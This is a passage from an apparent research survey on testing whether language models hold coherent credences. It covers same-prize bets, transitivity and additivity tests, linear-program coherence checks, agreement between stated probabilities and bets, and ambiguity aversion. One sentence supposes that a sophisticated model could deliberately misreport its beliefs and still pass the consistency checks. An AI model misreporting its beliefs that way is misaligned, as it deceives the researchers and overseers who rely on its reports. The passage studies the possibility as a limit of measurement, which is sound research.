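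Pooling can also create consistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture condition, with nearly identical rankings. Gemini satisfied the mixture condition on the averages despite failing it on all 12 sets. Averaging sets that satisfy the mixture condition always gives a result that satisfies it too, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. For same-prize bets, pooling the two orders of one question still makes sense, because the order of the tickets doesn't affect which event is more likely. Pooling different wordings or different events is harder to justify.

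The study by Pokharel and colleagues comes closest to comparing credences. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters compared pairs of households seeking homeless services and picked the more vulnerable one, which the prompt defined as the household that appeared more likely to need such services again within two years. There was no prize, but the models were in effect asked which of two events was more likely. In another task, they chose which of two emergency patients to treat first. Across the tasks, the coefficient of consistency was between 0.79 and 0.93, so about 2 to 5% of triples were cycles.

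Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of triples that form cycles stayed about the same as the number of households grew. In a simple Bradley–Terry simulation with equally spaced items, the share falls towards zero as items are added, because most triples then contain items that are far apart. They conclude that the models' errors don't mainly affect close neighbours. But they varied the number of households by taking random subsets of a fixed group. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the whole group, so the share would have stayed the same on average whatever caused the cycles. Checking how far apart the households in each cycle were would be more informative.

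Consistent choices and a stable ranking are different things. For families, Qwen2.5-7B had a lower coefficient of consistency than Llama 3 8B (0.79 against 0.87), but its overall rankings from two separate samples of pairs agreed more closely (a rank correlation of 0.93 against 0.88). Combining many comparisons can produce a stable ranking even when some choices form cycles. Conversely, a model could perfectly follow a new random order in every run, so a questioner should check both consistency and stability.

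Models that judge the quality of texts can be much less consistent. In *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), eight small open-weight models compared summaries and dialogue replies. When they judged how engaging the replies were, the average cycle rate was 0.44. The highest possible rate with six replies and one winner per pair is 0.40, so the figure probably includes pairs where the winner changed with the order of presentation. The study also used the comparisons alone to estimate how sharply each model distinguished between texts. On the summaries, this estimate had a correlation of 0.90 with freedom from cycles and 0.72 with agreement with human raters. This is some evidence that cycles are a sign of poor judgement, though it comes from only eight models.

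Reasoning before answering can hide near-ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the token probabilities of model judges that did and didn't write an explanation before answering. When GPT-4o ranked pairs of responses, the average spread of its judgements, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. After writing one explanation, a model can look certain about a pair that it would decide differently the next time. If we let the model reason, we should rerun both the reasoning and the answer several times rather than read the probabilities once.

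### Why transitivity is weak evidence of belief

A model that always takes the ticket on the more famous country will make perfectly transitive choices, because fame puts the countries in order. Population or length of name would do the same. Any rule that gives each event a score and picks the one with the higher score passes every test so far. Cycles are evidence against a stable credence ranking, but their absence is only weak evidence that the model is ranking events by likelihood.

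We can learn more from tickets on combinations of events, because likelihoods combine in particular ways. The experiments above could not have used such tickets, since two moral violations or two summaries can't sensibly be joined with "or".

### An event must not lose to a part of itself

The earlier choice between "Spain wins" and "Spain wins the final on penalties" tests inclusion, the rule that an event can't be less likely than a narrower event it includes. A model also breaks this rule if it clearly prefers a ticket on "Spain wins" to one on "Spain or Japan wins", though it may be indifferent if it gives Japan no chance. People often judge the narrower event more likely when it makes a better story, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

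This test catches some models that choose by fame. If Spain has a fame score of 9 and Japan has 5, a model that averages the scores gives "Spain or Japan" a 7, so it chooses Spain alone and fails. A model that looks only at the most famous name on each ticket gives both tickets a 9, so it is indifferent between them and passes.

A model that chooses at random fails half of these tests on average. A strong model will probably pass nearly all of them when the wording makes the overlap obvious, so less obvious cases are worth including, such as "a European country wins" against "Spain or France wins".

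### Additivity

The model that looks only at the most famous name still violates additivity, like the earlier one that ranked tickets by the best team on each. To test for this, we add the same event, which must not overlap with either of the original ones, to both tickets and see whether the preference changes. For the three World Cup favourites, suppose that a model answers as follows:

| Ticket taken | Ticket refused | Times taken (of 40) |
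| --- | --- | --- |
| Spain | France | 31 |
| France or Brazil | Spain or Brazil | 30 |

The first choice requires P(Spain) > P(France). Only one country can win, so the second requires P(France) + P(Brazil) > P(Spain) + P(Brazil). Brazil's probability cancels, leaving P(France) > P(Spain). No probabilities satisfy both inequalities, although neither choice looks odd by itself and the two choices don't form a cycle.

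The condition about overlap matters. Let A be "Spain reaches the semi-finals", B "France reaches the semi-finals" and C "Spain reaches the final". A model can sensibly find A more likely than B but "B or C" more likely than "A or C". Spain can't reach the final without reaching the semi-finals, so "A or C" is exactly as likely as A, while "B or C" may be much more likely than B.

Four countries form six pairs. For each pair, we can add either or both of the remaining countries to both bets, which gives 18 additivity tests. Random choices would fail about nine of them. As with cycles, only failures with clear majorities in both comparisons deserve much weight.

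The logistic rule with a fixed prize allows a stricter test of additivity. Under this rule, how often the model takes a ticket depends on the gap between the two credences, and adding Brazil to both sides leaves that gap unchanged. A model that takes Spain over France 31 times out of 40 should therefore take "Spain or Brazil" over "France or Brazil" about as often. If it does so only 21 times out of 40, that is still a majority, so its choices satisfy additivity, but either the longer tickets make its choices noisier or the rule is wrong.

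### Looking for a probability that fits

Rather than run these tests one by one, we can ask whether any probability fits all the choices. Give each outcome *i* an unknown probability *p*ᵢ, and write P(E) for the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes in event E. Then find the largest margin *m* for which

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ = 1, with every *p*ᵢ at least 0, and
P(ticket taken) − P(ticket refused) ≥ *m* for every clear choice.

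This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. If the largest *m* is positive, the solution is a probability that agrees with every choice; otherwise, no such probability exists.

Suppose that Spain, France, Brazil and Japan have reached the semi-finals, so one of them must win. The model chooses a bet on Spain over one on France, France over Brazil, Brazil over Japan, and "France or Brazil" over Spain. Probabilities of 4/9 for Spain, 3/9 for France, 2/9 for Brazil and 0 for Japan fit all four choices. They make each chosen bet more likely to win than the rejected one by at least 1/9, which is the largest margin possible. These probabilities show that the choices are coherent, but they aren't an estimate of the model's credences, because many other probabilities also fit, including some that give Japan a real chance.

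If the model also takes "France or Japan" over "Spain or Japan", the largest margin drops to 0. The software can also report which constraints block a positive margin. Here they are the new choice and the choice of Spain over France. In larger problems, a conflict may involve many choices at once, and it can occur even when the choices satisfy all of de Finetti's axioms, if they violate Scott's condition.

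A narrow majority, such as 21 of 40 answers favouring Spain, shouldn't decide whether the model is coherent. We can leave such pairs out, or let the program break any constraint for a penalty that rises with the size of the majority. The second version always has a solution, and its total penalty measures how far the choices are from fitting a probability.

How impressive a pass is depends on how often random answers would pass, which varies with the questions. If we ask only about the six pairs of single countries, the program accepts any transitive order, so random answers pass 37.5% of the time. If we ask all 25 questions that compare two tickets with no country in common, such as "Spain or Japan" against France, only 336 of the roughly 33.6 million possible sets of answers fit a probability distribution, so random answers pass about once in 100,000 tries. For other lists of questions,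 we can estimate the pass rate by running the program on random answers.

### Andrews's label-free tests

The program doesn't need to know who won the tournament. Andrews proposes to evaluate language models with tests of this kind, which he calls label-free because they need no correct answers or human ratings. Each rests on a representation theorem, which gives exact conditions for rational behaviour, so if a model passes, no further test of the same data can show that it is irrational in the sense concerned. He discusses three:

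| Theorem | What the model provides | What a pass establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De Finetti | Stated probabilities of related events | One probability fits them all |
| Afriat | Choices of goods at various prices and budgets | One utility fits the choices |
| Echenique and Saito | Divisions of a budget among assets that each pay in one possible outcome | One set of credences and one utility together fit the choices |

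The first uses stated probabilities and the other two use choices, but Afriat's test involves no uncertain events, so it doesn't measure credences. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on average in an earlier study based on Afriat's test, though that study used only two goods and relatively few budgets.

Echenique and Saito's test is the closest to same-prize bets, because it infers credences from choices alone. The model might divide $100 among assets that pay $1 if Spain wins, $1 if France wins and so on, with prices that change from question to question. Since the payoffs differ between outcomes, the test has to find credences and a utility together, and it assumes that each extra dollar is worth no more than the last. The linear program for same-prize bets needs no utility. But dividing a budget gives more detailed information than choosing a ticket, and tests whether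 the model combines its beliefs and values properly. In August 2026, Andrews wrote that tests of this third kind on language models did not appear to exist.

He suggests giving the model one fixed role within each batch of questions, because the choices it makes as a pessimist need not be consistent with those it makes as an optimist. He would also word the same problem in several ways and count any contradictions between the model's answers as violations. Both ideas suit same-prize bets, but the second is strict, since a model with stable credences could fail because one wording was confusing.

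Andrews stresses that a coherent model can still have absurd beliefs. Its choices could also reflect something other than belief. If a model scored each ticket by the total fame of the countries on it, its choices would satisfy transitivity, inclusion and additivity, and the linear program would find probabilities that fit, equal to each country's share of the total fame. We could test for this by telling the model that Spain's best players are injured and checking whether Spain falls in the ranking.

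## Do the choices agree with the probabilities the model states?

A model that bets on whichever event is more famous can pass every consistency test. But if we also ask it how likely each event is, and its answers don't follow fame, they will disagree with its bets. No published study appears to have made this comparison with same-prize bets, though several have compared stated probabilities with other kinds of decision.

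### The agreement test

We ask for the probabilities and offer the bets in separate conversations, because in a shared one the model could pick the bet that fits the probabilities it had just stated. For each pair of events, we then count how often the model bets on the event to which it gave the lower probability.

Suppose that the model in the invented World Cup example gives France a 17% chance on average, Spain 15%, Brazil 11% and Japan 3%. Its earlier bets compare with these numbers as follows:

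| Pair | Gap between stated probabilities | Bets on the event called less likely (of 40) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France – Spain | 2 points | 25 (63%) |
| Spain – Brazil | 4 points | 11 (28%) |
| France – Brazil | 6 points | 13 (33%) |
| Brazil – Japan | 8 points | 8 (20%) |
| Spain – Japan | 12 points | 2 (5%) |
| France – Japan | 14 points | 4 (10%) |

Of the 240 bets, 63 (26%) went to the event with the lower stated probability. That figure isn't very informative, because 25 of the 63 come from one pair of events to which the model gave nearly equal probabilities. It is more useful to know that disagreement becomes rarer as the gap between the stated probabilities widens, as we'd expect if the bets and the probabilities reflect the same ranking. A steady 26% at every gap would be more worrying, since the model would then bet against its stated probabilities as often when they were far apart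 as when they were close.

The prompt for the probabilities should resemble the prompt for the bets. The bet prompt shows both events, so it's fairest to ask for both probabilities together, with each event listed first equally often. Models also tend to state round numbers, so they will give both events in some pairs the same probability. An experimenter should count these pairs separately, because equal probabilities don't predict which bet the model will choose.

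### How much disagreement comes from noise

Suppose a model has credences of 0.55 and 0.48 in two events, and each probability it states varies around the credence with a standard deviation of 0.10. The difference between the two stated probabilities then has a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.14, which is twice the true gap of 0.07. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the model states a higher probability for the event it finds less likely 31% of the time. In those cases, it will seem to bet against its own beliefs even if it always bets on the event it finds more likely.

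| True gap | Wrong order, one report of each event | Wrong order, average of ten reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 44% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 13% |
| 0.07 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 24% | 1% |
| 0.20 | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 2% | under 0.1% |

The bets are noisy too. If the model takes the wrong ticket 10% of the time, the expected disagreement at a gap of 0.07 rises from 31% to 35%.

An experimenter doesn't know the true gaps but can estimate the noise by repeating the questions. In this example, two rounds of single reports would put the events in opposite orders 43% of the time. So if the bets disagree with the reports 35% of the time, they match the reports better than the reports match each other, and we have no evidence of a conflict.

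Repeating one prompt may not reveal all of the noise. When Andrews and Sarkar put the same questions to GPT-OSS-120B five times, 95% of the answers were the same each time. More repetitions would hardly have changed the averages, but a new wording might have. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, and its estimate was 3%. When they asked whether the death toll would "reach four figures", its estimate was 10%. Repetitions should therefore include several wordings.

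### Models that bet against their stated beliefs

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, report the most striking disagreements. They used open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the models' knowledge cutoffs. They measured the beliefs of seven models separately from stated probabilities and from token probabilities. They then showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet so as to maximise either its money or the logarithm of its money.

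A model that gives an event a 55% chance should bet on it if the market gives it 40%, and against it if the market gives it 70%. The two utilities lead to different sizes for the best bet but the same side. No model picked the side that fitted its belief more than 79% of the time, and many, including the GPT models, picked the wrong side more often than not. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than not betting at all would have been.

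Noise alone can't explain the worst of these results, because it pushes agreement down towards 50% but not below. Each model also tended to bet on the same side under both utilities, with a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90. So the bets followed something fairly stable other than the measured belief.

The models may have ignored the price and backed the side they expected to win. A model with a credence of 0.55 in an event that the market puts at 70% should bet against it, since a dollar on the event returns $1.43 if it happens and a dollar against it returns $3.33 if it doesn't. A model that backs the side it finds more likely will bet on the event instead, which would be the right choice if the two tickets paid the same prize. A model could therefore do badly in this experiment and well in the agreement test.

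The market price is also new evidence, which the model didn't have when it stated its probability. This is a smaller problem, because a model that raises its probability from 55% towards the market's 70% should still bet against the event as long as it stays below 70%.

Pal and colleagues also ran a test that uses only how a model's answers rank by confidence. They told each model that its answer to a question was wrong, and checked whether it defended its more confident answers more often. A score of 1 means that it always defended its answers more often as its confidence rose, and −1 means the reverse. Across four sets of questions, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.59 when they measured confidence by repeated sampling, but only 0.04 when they used token probabilities. Some apparent conflicts between belief and action may therefore come from how researchers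 measure belief.

### Could the stated probabilities be guiding the decisions?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask whether someone who held the probabilities a model states, and chose at least roughly in line with some set of values, could have made the model's decisions. They sampled 200 cases from each of four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, and children with fever or crying. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. They tested GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

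Their monotonicity check is close to the agreement test. As the stated probability rises, the decisions should shift towards those worth more when the patient is ill. The researchers sorted the cases into five groups by stated probability. To avoid assuming what each decision was worth to the model, they used a linear program to search for values under which the decisions shifted in the expected direction from each group to the next. Of the 16 combinations of model and task, nine showed a clear shift in the expected direction, six were consistent with no shift between some of the groups, and one (Llama on fever) shifted in the wrong direction.

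Same-prize bets require no such search. Whatever the prize is worth, the model should take the ticket on A more often as the gap between its stated probabilities for A and B grows.

Their other main check, called sufficiency, tests whether the decision helps predict if the patient is ill once we know the stated probability. If it does, the check fails, because the decision contains information that the stated probability leaves out. All 16 combinations failed, though often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 15% for Llama and 5 to 6% for the other models.

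Failing the check doesn't necessarily mean that the model held something back. If the stated number is a noisy reading of a credence, the decision is a second reading of the same credence, and the two together are more accurate than the number alone. The check is still useful for same-prize bets, where it can be applied to pairs of events with equal stated probabilities once the results are known. If exactly one event happened in each of 400 such pairs, and the model had bet on that event in 240 of them, the bets almost certainly contain information that is missing from the stated probabilities.

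The researchers also asked for each probability again, this time telling the model that they would score its answer by squared error. A forecaster does best on average under that rule by stating its actual credence, so, as in a test of prize independence, its answers shouldn't change. GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's answers changed about as much as they did between repetitions of the ordinary prompt. Llama's changed much more.

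Yamin, Tang and colleagues prove that if monotonicity and sufficiency both hold, the data can't distinguish the model from some near-rational decision-maker who really holds the stated beliefs. This doesn't show that the model itself holds them, because a sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass these checks.

### An order can survive when the numbers don't

To avoid relying on any single noisy answer, Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's belief about each case from its answers to 16 prompts, three asking about probability and 13 asking for a decision. They used the answers about probability to predict the decisions, and vice versa. When a kind of decision or a field was left out of the fitting, the predictions remained accurate for the strongest models but became much less accurate for weaker ones. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one brought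 no detectable improvement for any model, so there is no sign in these answers that the models hold one belief when they state probabilities and another when they make decisions.

Their results on framing are the most relevant to credence rankings. The weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when a prompt presented the decision as a bet, but their decisions still varied systematically with the inferred belief. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it can be useful to describe even these models as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily probabilities.

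A method that uses only the order of a model's credences can still work when the model's bets don't match its stated probabilities. Suppose a model squares its credences when it bets. It will turn down a bet that wins two points or loses one on an event whose stated probability is 50%, because it bets as if the probability were 25%, which is below the break-even 33%. That choice contradicts the stated probability, but the model's same-prize bets will still follow the order of its stated probabilities because squaring preserves order.

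The argument has limits. The weakest models' decisions were only loosely related to their inferred beliefs, and ignoring the scale of those beliefs doesn't remove that noise. The statistical model also assumes that a higher belief never makes a model less likely to act, so a reversed order could show up only as poor predictions. Finally, each analysis covered only one kind of case, such as patients at risk of kidney disease. If a model distorts its credences about one kind of event but not another, their order can change. For example, squaring a credence of 0.50 in an election result gives 0.25, which is below an undistorted credence of 0.30 in a football result.

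### Training a model to act on its own numbers

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tried to remove the disagreement by training. They gave six small models 200 cases from 20 fields and asked each model to act or hold back, with different penalties for the two kinds of mistake. One version set a penalty of 100 for giving a student unnecessary support and 1,000 for a dropout that support could have prevented, which makes support worthwhile when the chance of dropping out is above 9%. Each model stated a probability in the same answer as its decision.

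When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same answer. The costs also shifted the stated probabilities. Some movement was inevitable because the researchers compared one new report with the average of five earlier ones. With a standard deviation of 0.10 per report, the new report and the average would differ by about 0.09 on average even if the costs had no effect. After allowing for this, the shift was still between 0.16 and 0.24.

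The training examples paired each model's own earlier probability with the decision that followed from it, so the models learned consistency rather than accuracy. Contradictions fell for every model trained to answer without reasoning. The gains carried over well to new fields, but less well to new ways of describing the costs. When training had left out a whole class of descriptions, such as bets and trades, 16 to 43% of the decisions still contradicted the stated probability. Models trained to write out the calculation did best on familiar descriptions, with error rates under 2% for three of the six. But on unfamiliar classes, three of them did worse than they had before training when asked to reason step by step.

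Many of these errors may come from mistakes in applying the costs rather than from the models' beliefs. Three of the untrained models contradicted themselves in only 5 to 8% of decisions when they reasoned first. A same-prize bet doesn't require applying costs, so a high error rate here doesn't predict a high rate in the agreement test.

Training also makes agreement less informative. If a model has learned to write down a probability and derive its decision from it, a match between the two shows mainly that it can follow the rule. Models without this training can do the same when they reason. A model offered tickets on Spain and France might write that Spain has a 16% chance and France 14%, then take Spain. Its bet would then only reflect the probabilities it had just written down. An experimenter can check how often this happens by looking for probabilities in any visible reasoning and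 repeating the test with reasoning turned off.

### When the stated probabilities contradict each other

So far, the stated probabilities have been the standard for judging the bets, but they can be wrong in ways that a sensible bettor shouldn't copy. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and it gave 60%. In a separate conversation, it gave an 80% chance that Russia would control at least 75%. By the inclusion rule, the model should choose a ticket on "at least 70%" over one on "at least 75%". The agreement test would count that choice as contradicting the stated probabilities, even though the choice is correct and the probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

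The full experiment used 30 sets of questions based on a forecasting benchmark. Ten sets asked about an event and its complement, ten about six nested events such as rising thresholds, and ten about one event in two wordings. When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the sets contained a contradiction for almost every combination of model and set type. When they asked a whole set in one conversation, the share of sets with a contradiction dropped to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

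They counted any contradiction, however small, so noise could account for many of them. Suppose six nested events have credences 0.05 apart, and each reported credence has a standard deviation of 0.10. The reports would put the first and second events in the right order 64% of the time, and the same goes for the third and fourth, and the fifth and sixth. All three pairs would be right only 26% of the time, so a model with coherent credences would contradict itself in at least 74% of such sets. Some differences between rewordings may also be legitimate. One pair of questions asked whether courts would "block" restrictions on postal voting and whether they would "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

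The Donbas answers are harder to attribute to noise, because Gemma 4 31B made the same mistake, giving 70% and 80%. Both models also thought Nvidia's share price more likely to close below $140 during 2026 than below $150. They may have treated the threshold as a clue to the current price. People usually ask about levels near the current one, so a model that doesn't know the share price could take a question about $140 as a sign that it is already close to $140. Each answer would then be reasonable given what the model had seen, even though the two contradict each other. A same-prize bet avoids this because both thresholds appear in the same prompt.

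Stated probabilities can be incoherent and still rank events in an order that a coherent probability fits. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 presidential election and 55% that someone else would. These add up to 105%, but a coherent probability can still put the two events in the same order. The model also gave a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan 35%, and no blockade or quarantine 88%. If it gave some other event 30% and that event's opposite 75%, its order would fail the complement test, because it would rank the blockade above the other event and also "no blockade" above the other event's opposite. We can find such conflicts by running the linear program from the previous section on the order of the stated probabilities. If no coherent probability fits that order, coherent bets must disagree with it in at least one comparison.

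The Dutch books of Andrews and Sarkar show how far apart two stated probabilities must be before incoherence can't reverse their order. They divided a stock's next daily return into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events made from them, such as "the return falls in one of the two middle ranges". In one set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B gave the two middle ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but gave their combination 0.8167. Someone who bought bets on the two ranges and sold a bet on their combination, in equal amounts, would gain about 1.1% of the total stake whatever the return was.

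The largest guaranteed profit is also the smallest *d* for which the stated probabilities can be made coherent by changing each by at most *d*. If two stated probabilities are more than 2*d* apart, this correction can't reverse their order, because at worst the higher one falls by *d* and the lower one rises by *d*. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average *d* of the 15 models, at 0.002, so on average a gap of more than 0.4 percentage points was enough to rule out a reversal. For Mistral Small 3.2, the average was 0.199, so the gap had to be about 40 points. The models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

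Context affected the numbers too. Andrews and Sarkar added seven irrelevant notes to the prompt, and a remark that the user's "gut says the probability is around 70%" was one of the two that raised incoherence most. A mention of having had coffee that morning also raised it. If the agreement test adds a sentence to one prompt, such as a reminder about the prize, it should add the same sentence to the other.

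As in the work of Filbry and colleagues, asking about all the events together made the stated probabilities almost perfectly coherent. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence, but asking about two loosely related events together increased it. The events in a same-prize bet are usually loosely related, so a careful experimenter would collect the stated probabilities both in pairs and as one complete list, and check whether the bets agree better with one than the other.

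### What a disagreement means

Suppose a model gives a rail strike a 30% chance and an interest-rate cut 45%, but bets on the strike in 34 of 40 trials. If this mismatch persists over enough repetitions and several wordings, we can rule out noise. Then either the model's stated probabilities don't match its credences, its bets don't, or it has no stable credences.

When the bets and the stated probabilities disagree, the stated probabilities are probably wrong if they change with the wording while the bets stay the same, or if a consistent set of probabilities could produce the order of the bets but not the stated order. The best evidence would come from many such disagreements about events whose outcomes are known. If the events the model bet on happen more often than the ones it called more likely, the bets contain better information. For the strongest models, the limited evidence suggests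 that the stated probabilities are slightly incomplete rather than badly wrong. These models failed the sufficiency check by a small margin, and a single stated probability predicted their other answers almost as well as an inferred belief did.

If the stated probabilities hold steady across wordings but the bets change with the position of the ticket or the size of the prize, that suggests a problem with the bets. It also helps to ask the model which is more likely, the strike or the rate cut, without offering a ticket or asking for a number. If the model picks the rate cut, something about betting has probably changed its answer. If it picks the strike, the trouble is more likely in turning a belief into a number.

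If the model has no stable credence, its stated probabilities and its bets will both vary when the questions are repeated. They could also vary because the model reaches different conclusions in different conversations. To separate these explanations, an experimenter can have the model reason about both events once, without giving a number or choosing a ticket. The experimenter then copies that conversation, asks for the probabilities in one copy, and offers the bet in the other. Smolin and Wilder tried a similar design with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. Stated probabilities and decisions generally predicted each other better when both followed the same reasoning. If the disagreement disappears in this version, the model has a credence in each conversation, but not one that lasts from one conversation to the next.

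Finally, the model's bets may disagree with its stated probabilities even when both are stable. This could happen if the model avoids tickets on events whose chances it doesn't know. In that case, disagreements should be most common when one ticket depends on a known chance, such as a draw from an urn, and the other depends on an unknown one, such as the chance of a strike.

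## How unknown chances distort a ranking although the prizes are equal

Suppose someone prefers a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads to one that pays $100 if there is a rail strike this year. The rule used so far implies that they find a strike less likely than heads. But they might think a strike is slightly more likely and still choose the coin ticket, because they know the chance of heads and can only guess the chance of a strike. Many people avoid such ambiguity even when the prizes are equal, and their choices then give the wrong ranking.

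### Ellsberg's urns

The standard example comes from Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and there are four possible tickets:

| Ticket | Red is drawn | Black is drawn | Yellow is drawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
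| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg asked people to choose between betting on "red" and on "black", and then between betting on "red or yellow" and on "black or yellow". Very often they chose "red" the first time and "black or yellow" the second.

Adding yellow to both tickets reverses the preference between red and black. This violates the additivity axiom, so no probabilities fit these choices. The utility of money can't explain the reversal, because every ticket pays either $100 or nothing. Ellsberg adds that people can't be looking only at the best and worst outcomes, since these are also the same for every ticket.

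Both popular tickets have a known chance of winning. "Red" wins with a chance of exactly 1/3, while the chance for "black" could be anything from 0 to 2/3. "Black or yellow" wins with a chance of exactly 2/3, while the chance for "red or yellow" could be anything from 1/3 to 1. A minority of people made the opposite choice both times, which violates additivity just as much.

Ellsberg's other example uses two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on within either urn. But they would rather draw from Urn II whether they have to bet on red or on black. The chances of red and black add up to 1 in each urn, so both colours can't be more likely in Urn II. People who first saw two balls from Urn I, one red and one black, were somewhat less reluctant to bet on it, but the pattern remained.

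Natural events can have the same effect. Ellsberg imagines an American who has never heard of cricket. He expects this person to bet sensibly on a die roll that decides whether England bats first, but wouldn't be surprised if their bets on England winning the match violated the axioms.

### How the weight can depend on the source

One explanation is that people have ordinary credences but don't weight them all in the same way. The earlier discussion of distorted probabilities showed that a weighting function *w* does no harm as long as it rises with credence and applies equally to both events. Now suppose that it also depends on the source, *s*, meaning the mechanism that produces the uncertainty, such as one urn or one election. The prize is the same for every ticket, so only the weight matters, and a bet on A is worth

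W(A) = *w*ₛ(P(A)).

For example, suppose that a person takes the chances of coin tosses at face value but multiplies every credence about an election by 0.8, unless the event is certain. Three candidates are running, and one of them must win:

| Event | Credence | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate A wins | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| A coin lands heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Candidate B wins | 0.30 | 0.24 |
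| A coin lands heads twice in a row | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Candidate C wins | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The person finds A's victory more likely than heads but takes the ticket on heads, because 0.50 is more than 0.44. They also bet on two heads in a row over candidate B. Their bets still put the three candidates in the correct order, and the two coin events too. Only comparisons between a candidate and a coin event are wrong, and only when the credences are fairly close. The person would choose the ticket on a candidate over heads if their credence in that candidate's victory were above 0.625, since 0.8 × 0.625 is 0.5.

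Several of the earlier tests can't detect this problem. Each event still has a single weight, so the choices are transitive and satisfy prize independence.

Rankings within a source are reliable only if the same weighting applies to all of its events, which isn't always true. In Ellsberg's first example, red and black balls are in the same urn, but people know the chance of drawing red and not the chance of drawing black. Someone who follows Spanish football closely and has never watched Japan play may also weight the two teams' chances differently, although both are in the same World Cup.

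Two well-known theories describe the same choices without a weighting function, and Formenti gives the formulas for both. In maxmin expected utility, the chooser considers a range of probabilities and values each ticket at its lowest expected utility in that range, so "black" is worth less than "red" because there might be no black balls. In Choquet expected utility, the chooser gives events numbers that need not add up like probabilities, such as 1/6 each for black and yellow but 2/3 for "black or yellow".

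Ellsberg's rule is less pessimistic than maxmin, since it averages the chooser's best estimate with the worst case. Suppose the two get equal weight and the best estimate is that 30 balls are black. Then "black" is worth half of 1/3 plus half of 0, or 1/6, and "red or yellow" is worth half of 2/3 plus half of 1/3, or 1/2. The tickets with known chances keep their values of 1/3 and 2/3, so the chooser prefers "red" to "black" and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow".

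### The complement test

If someone takes a ticket on heads over one on candidate A, we can't tell from that choice alone whether they think A is unlikely to win or dislike betting on an unknown chance. The complement test separates these explanations by also offering a choice between tickets on tails and on A losing. A preference based on credence has to reverse, from the coin to the candidate.

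Suppose two people both prefer the ticket on heads to the ticket on A. The first has a credence of 0.40 in A's victory and no dislike of ambiguity. Offered "A loses" or tails, this person takes "A loses" because they think it has a 60% chance. The second is the person in the table above, whose credence in A's victory is 0.55. They have a credence of 0.45 in "A loses" but give it a weight of only 0.36, so they take tails. They have rejected the election ticket both times, which a low credence in A can't explain.

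| A or heads? | Not-A or tails? | What the choices suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Tails | A is more likely than heads |
| Heads | Not-A | A is less likely than heads |
| Heads | Tails | The chooser avoids the unknown chance |
| A | Not-A | The chooser prefers the unknown chance |

Noise can also produce the last two rows. Someone who is indifferent in both questions and picks at random will land in one of them half the time, so the pattern has to persist over repetitions to count as more than noise.

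Ellsberg's second question is a complement test of his first, since "black or yellow" is the complement of red and "red or yellow" is the complement of black. The two-urn example works the same way.

If ambiguity only ever makes a ticket less attractive, the complement test detects every ranking error between an ambiguous event and one with a known chance. Suppose A is ambiguous and more likely than B, whose chance is known, but the chooser takes B. Not-A is then less likely than not-B and also ambiguous, so the chooser takes not-B as well and fails the test. However, a failure doesn't show which choice was wrong. If the person in our example had a credence of 0.45 in A, they would again choose heads and then tails, but this time only the choice of heads would match their credences.

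The test can miss errors if ambiguity makes some tickets more attractive. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann studied more than 500 people and found the usual aversion for gains of moderate likelihood. At lower likelihoods, people were either neutral or preferred the ambiguous option. Suppose that someone gives an ambiguous event a credence of 0.10 but a weight of 0.20, and gives its complement a credence of 0.90 but a weight of 0.80. We compare it with drawing a red ball from an urn in which 15% of the balls are red:

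- They take the ambiguous event over red, because 0.20 is more than 0.15.
- They take "not red" over the complement of the ambiguous event, because 0.85 is more than 0.80.

The preference reverses, as it should, so this person passes the test. But the ranking is wrong because they find the ambiguous event less likely than red. Someone with a credence of 0.20 would make the same choices.

We can also measure how far someone's bets depart from a credence ranking. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, look for the point at which a person is indifferent between bets on two colours, then do the same for the complementary bets. For someone with a credence ranking, the two points are the same. The further apart they are, the stronger the effect of ambiguity.

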